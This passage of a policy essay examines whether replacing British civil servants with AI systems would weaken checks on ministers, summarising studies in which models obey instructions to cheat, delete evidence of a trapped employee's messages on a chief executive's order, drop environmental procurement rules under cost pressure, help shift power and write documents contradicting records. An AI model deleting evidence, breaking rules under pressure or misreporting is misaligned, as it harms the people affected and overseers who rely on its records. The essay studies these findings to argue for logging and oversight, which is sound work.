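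These cases count against the idea that formal vetoes protect people from bad automation. A second chamber votes on new laws, but both systems ran mostly under laws that already existed or that officials said were sufficient. The cases also count against relying too much on human officials, since lawyers in both countries noticed the problem and their superiors carried on. But two scandals cannot show whether high-veto countries have more or fewer such scandals, and neither government was trying to entrench itself in power. The argument that low-veto democracies are more exposed is strongest for deliberate abuse, where a government would also need new laws or control over its opponents.

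### Would an AI model refuse?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct comparison of people and machines. In one experiment, participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them, and higher reported numbers earned more money. Other participants or AI models then acted as the agents. In a second experiment, the agents reported income for tax. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

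The human participants were strangers on the internet who risked only a few cents, while a civil servant who defies a minister risks a career, so officials probably refuse less often than these participants did. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Warnings against dishonesty made them comply less, but the only warning that worked well on all four was one bluntly forbidding the specific act, placed at the end of the user's instructions, and a government that wanted obedience would have no reason to add it.

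An earlier part of the research may matter more to ministers. When people reported the die rolls themselves, 95% were honest, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit. The dial let people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. A minister could likewise give an AI system a savings target and let it find the method. A human official given the same target might ask what the minister meant and record the answer.

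Newer models vary widely. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, put 16 models in charge of monitoring staff messages at a fictional bank. An employee finds evidence of fraud, confronts the chief executive and sends a message saying that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the AI to delete the employee's messages. Seven models did so in all ten runs and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time, while the company's older GPT-4.1 always deleted the evidence. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also a newer model, deleted it in nine runs out of ten. This is one melodramatic scenario, which some models may have recognised as a test. Still, most models did the same thing in almost every run, which supports the assumption that copies of one model will refuse or obey together.

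Routine administration looks more like the test in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). Twelve models had to recommend suppliers for a company under an environmental rule that required certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. Nearly all the models obeyed a firmly worded rule when nothing else was at stake, but across the range of wordings and fines, compliance ran from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Mentioning a small fine and a low risk of being caught cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. Managers who wanted to save money also got models to drop the rule. A minister could easily pressure an AI official that behaved like this into breaking rules.

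Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, asked 24 models for help with shifting power from one party to another. The models refused 23.6% of requests in which the user would gain power at someone else's expense, ranging from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. A low refusal rate is not always a fault, because many such requests are legitimate. A person may fairly want a rival's job, for example. The requests came from ordinary users and did not specify a method, whereas in a department the instruction would come from a superior. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that models were more likely to comply with unsafe requests when the other party had higher status.

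Officials warn ministers more often than they refuse them. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, placed ten models in simulated public services whose records contained problems such as missing data and unfair allocations. With vague instructions, the models read the records in 97% of runs but produced something or set themselves a task in only 19%. With an explicit task, they usually did it, but in half the runs they never opened the main records. An official who skipped the records could not warn the minister about the problems in them. Most of the models were small or old, though, and a later one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on at least one of the problems in 87% of runs when asked to see what needed doing. In 35% of runs it also wrote a document that contradicted the records.

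### Does Britain have much restraint to lose?

British officials may restrain ministers so little that replacing them with AI would not matter much. They must carry out unwise orders and are allowed to carry out legally doubtful ones, so the table's row with a 1% refusal rate probably describes Westminster better than the basic case does. In that row, automation raises the order's chance of success in the low-veto country by about 15 percentage points, compared with 49 in the basic case. But the model includes only refusals. Officials also slow ministers down by asking questions, recording objections and demanding written directions, and ministers may drop a bad idea because they expect this.

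AI might do some of this work better than officials, who may risk a promotion by raising legal doubts. Software could check every draft against the law and flag a doubt as often as necessary. In Australia, such a check might have brought Robodebt's legal problem to Cabinet, provided that nobody could delete the warning before it got there.

A stronger reply is that a governing party can remove a prime minister within days, and automating the civil service would leave its MPs in place. American presidents hardly face this restraint. But MPs can act only on what they know. Boris Johnson's ministers began to resign after a former senior official publicly contradicted Downing Street, and fewer people will be able to do that if AI systems handle more of the government's business. MPs are also much less likely to remove a prime minister who is winning elections.

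Formal vetoes can also fail because they are slow. The Lawfare agenda warns that AI agents could act before a court has time to stop them, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards. Rozenshtein worries about presidents using fast-moving threats to justify emergency powers, since American courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies. British courts overturned the 2019 prorogation in less than four weeks, which is fast for a court but much slower than software can act. The bottom row of the table assumes that automation halves the power of vetoes as well as removing officials. The order's chance of success then rises by 43 percentage points in the high-veto country and by just over 50 in the low-veto country, so the gap between the two increases nearly closes. Even then, the high-veto country would stop 45% of such orders and the low-veto country 14%.

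A low-veto parliament can at least act quickly to protect itself. Rozenshtein points out that an American president can veto limits on his own power. A British government with a majority could pass an Act within months requiring a named official to approve certain decisions. The next government could repeal it as easily, and Parliament has already relaxed the rules on automated decisions once, in 2025. But repeal would take a public bill, which the Lords could delay for about a year. A safeguard in an Act is therefore harder to remove than one in a policy document, which a minister can cancel alone.

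### AI that obeys the law

One proposed remedy is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) finds some reason for optimism in an experiment in which most models refused more than 90% of requests to break the laws of war. The procurement test suggests models are less dependable when the rule is mundane and the person asking wants to save money.

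Deciding what counts as law would also be difficult. In 2024 the British government and its senior officials' union went to court over whether officials' duty to "comply with the law" covered treaties. Whoever configured an AI system would have to answer that question before the system received any orders.

An AI system could also obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, a risk that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) acknowledges. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find loopholes that people might never notice. A government could similarly ask for the most power it can legally get. This could fairly be described as constitutional hardball, and an AI that followed only the law would have no reason to decline. Westminster systems are particularly exposed because courts cannot enforce conventions.

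The most serious limit is that a British majority can change the law. Law-following AI could help to enforce an entrenched constitution that the government cannot easily alter, but in Britain it would enforce whatever Parliament had most recently enacted. Current models often question a rule's legitimacy but still usually refuse to help people get round it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models considered whether such flaws undermined the rule in 57.5% of cases, but helped in between 7.7% and 58% of cases, depending on the model. Letting software choose which Acts to follow would be unacceptable, but law-following AI would mainly protect Britain against ministers who act without legal authority, and a government with a majority can usually get that authority.

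### Rules written by AI companies

Developers' own rules could cover some cases that the law does not. Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic says its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI's rules oppose eroding civic participation. In its rules, Anthropic explicitly compares its Claude models to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past power grabs needed. Forethought wants developers to adopt such rules, test whether their models follow them and write them into government contracts.

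PowerBench suggests that models apply such principles unevenly, with refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranging from about 1% to 35%. Governments can also get round a company that objects. The Trump administration used Llama 2, a model that anyone can download, to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering resignation terms, and Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped it. The Lawfare agenda also lists American attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards against government misuse.

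Another objection is that if a British department relied on an American company's model, the company's idea of legitimate power could work as a veto that no British voter or judge controls. Such a veto would be tolerable in a clear case, such as blocking the cancellation of an election, but much harder to defend in a dispute like the one over Rwanda, where elected politicians and judges disagreed about what the government could lawfully do.

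Buying from several developers would reduce both problems. Four of Rivasseau's 16 models never deleted the evidence. A government that picked one model at random would have a 25% chance of getting one of those four, and one that picked three would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one. Using three models helps only if the work needs all three and ministers who want obedience cannot choose the models themselves. Forethought recommends using several suppliers for military AI, where a single obedient system would be most dangerous.

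### Logs and Parliament

The evidence for logging is better. Okamoto and colleagues examined more than 6,000 cases in which a model broke the purchasing rule, and in 96% of them the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule. An auditor who read those records would have found most of the violations. Human officials seldom leave such a clear record of why they complied. Logs also partly replace the leaks that AI systems will not make, as long as someone outside the department can read them.

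The logs would need protection from both the government and the AI system itself. Rivasseau's agents could delete messages, and most did when their boss asked. Starmer's self-deleting WhatsApp messages suggest that leaving record-keeping to ministers would not be enough. An Act could require departments to store logs where they cannot alter them and give the National Audit Office a right to inspect them.

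Parliament would then need to be able to use what it received. In the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*, Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy argues that power will shift further towards governments unless legislatures adopt AI tools and train their members and staff. The Lawfare agenda includes the question of whether government systems could send automatic updates to congressional committees or report wrongdoing to them. In Britain, such updates and reports would give MPs information they now get only if an official speaks up or the Commons votes to demand papers.

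Better information does not help if the majority prefers not to act on it, as when Labour MPs voted down an inquiry into Starmer. The House of Lords may be a better place than the Commons for a committee that reads the logs, because no party has a majority there and peers do not depend on the whips to keep their seats. The prime minister's unlimited power to appoint peers could undo that advantage, so the Prospect column's proposal to abolish that power would also protect the committee's scrutiny.
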